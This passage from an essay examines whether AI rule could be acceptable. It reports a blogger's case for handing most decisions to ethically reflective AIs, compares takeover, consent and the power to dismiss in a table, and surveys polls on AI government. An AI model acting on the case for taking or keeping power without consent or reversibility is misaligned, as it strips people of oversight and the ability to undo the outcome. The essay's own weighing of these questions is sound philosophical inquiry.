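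The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would welcome such an outcome. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital and fears that people would neglect them on a vast scale, so he thinks continued human control would disenfranchise far more beings than it protected. He would give most major decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics, but only once they have proved trustworthy and have run smaller things well, such as a company. People could keep the solar system while the AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also suspects that voting matters only for its results, since nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments to develop.

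The cancer example works for questions about means. A patient trusts her oncologist about which drug will shrink a tumour, but she decides for herself whether six more months of life are worth the side effects, and many political questions are also about ends. Bentham's Bulldog thinks wise machines could be better judges of ends too. His argument from numbers is stronger. If the handover would benefit billions of digital minds for every person who lost the vote, it might be right even if each person lost something important. This depends on whether digital minds have experiences, which nobody knows, and on whether machines would treat them better than people would. Even if both are true, the argument would show that the loss was worth accepting, not that there was no loss.

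### Changing one thing at a time

The original case leaves out how the machines came to power. The table starts with a version in which they took over without asking and changes it in several ways. Comfort is equally certain in every version.

| Version | Did people agree to it? | Can they end it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No | No | Machines |
| Informed vote | Yes, by a large majority | No | Machines |
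| Power to dismiss | No | Yes | Machines |
| Later generations | Their ancestors did | No | Machines |
| A few owners | No | No | A dozen people |

A fair and well-informed vote removes much of the indignation, because nobody has taken anything from the majority by force. The minority can still complain, and unlike the losers of an ordinary election, they will never get another chance. Those who voted yes can't easily say that anyone wronged them, but they may still have lost something, because people can freely make bad bargains. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, even with full consent, because a free choice that ends all later free choices defeats its own purpose.

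If the machines took over without asking, but people could dismiss them by a majority vote, most of the objection would disappear, even though nobody had agreed to the takeover. But the vote would have to work in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a formal right to overrule a superintelligence is not enough without the capacity to use it. Being able to take power back is valuable even when comfort is certain, because people might one day want something else, such as a harder and more adventurous life.

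The great-grandchildren of the people who voted never agreed to the result, but nobody agrees to a country's constitution before being born there either. This is tolerable mainly because adults can change the constitution. Thomas Jefferson suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years, a period he worked out from mortality tables, so that the dead would not govern the living. When people born under the machines object that they never consented, they are therefore largely objecting that they can't reverse the decision. They haven't lost power in the ordinary sense, since they never had it, but they may still be worse off without it, as someone who never learned to read is worse off even if she doesn't miss it.

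Many people would find rule by a dozen owners worse than rule by machines, even if life were just as comfortable. Consent and reversibility can't explain this, because the two kinds of rule are alike in both respects. Part of the reason is probably distrust of the owners, even though the case assumes equal comfort. The rest seems to be about equality, since the owners have set themselves above everyone else, while rule by machines puts no person above another. Someone who cares most about humanity's potential might prefer the owners, because human beings would at least still be in charge.

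The value of governing in itself is easier to judge in a case where everyone agreed to be ruled by machines, can dismiss them at any time and never wants to. People in this case lack only the activity of governing, with its campaigns, meetings and arguments about the budget. Aristotle thought that taking part in politics was part of a good life, and some people love it. But most people today leave nearly all of it to others, and it is hard to believe that their lives are much worse for it. So for most people, the loss in the original case comes more from being unable to take up governing if they wanted to than from not doing it.

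### What people say they would accept

In polls, a substantial minority say they would accept government by AI. Bischof (2019) reports a poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, a quarter of whom would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41% of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control the majority of public policy, while 49% were opposed. The Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, sponsored that poll, which covered 1,496 people according to The Christian Post's *Survey*.

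Other surveys find that people want help from AI but don't want it to make the final decisions. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI but strongly oppose handing over democratic decisions to it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 49% of respondents wanted the government to use less AI and 19% wanted it to use more.

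Familiarity with AI has not clearly made people more willing to let it make decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom and finds that far fewer people in the later survey wanted AI to make decisions with humans stepping in only when necessary. The only exception was hiring, where the share rose from about 18% to 20%.

Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the question closest to this case, because it told Americans to assume that AI had proved more accurate than people at reading medical scans. 81% still wanted to rely on both AI and a human, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. The 81% may have thought that two readers would catch more problems than one would, which is a concern about safety rather than control.

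None of these polls included a question about giving up power permanently. A voter who says she would prefer AI to politicians may mostly be expressing a low opinion of politicians, and may assume she could vote them back in if the AI turned out worse.
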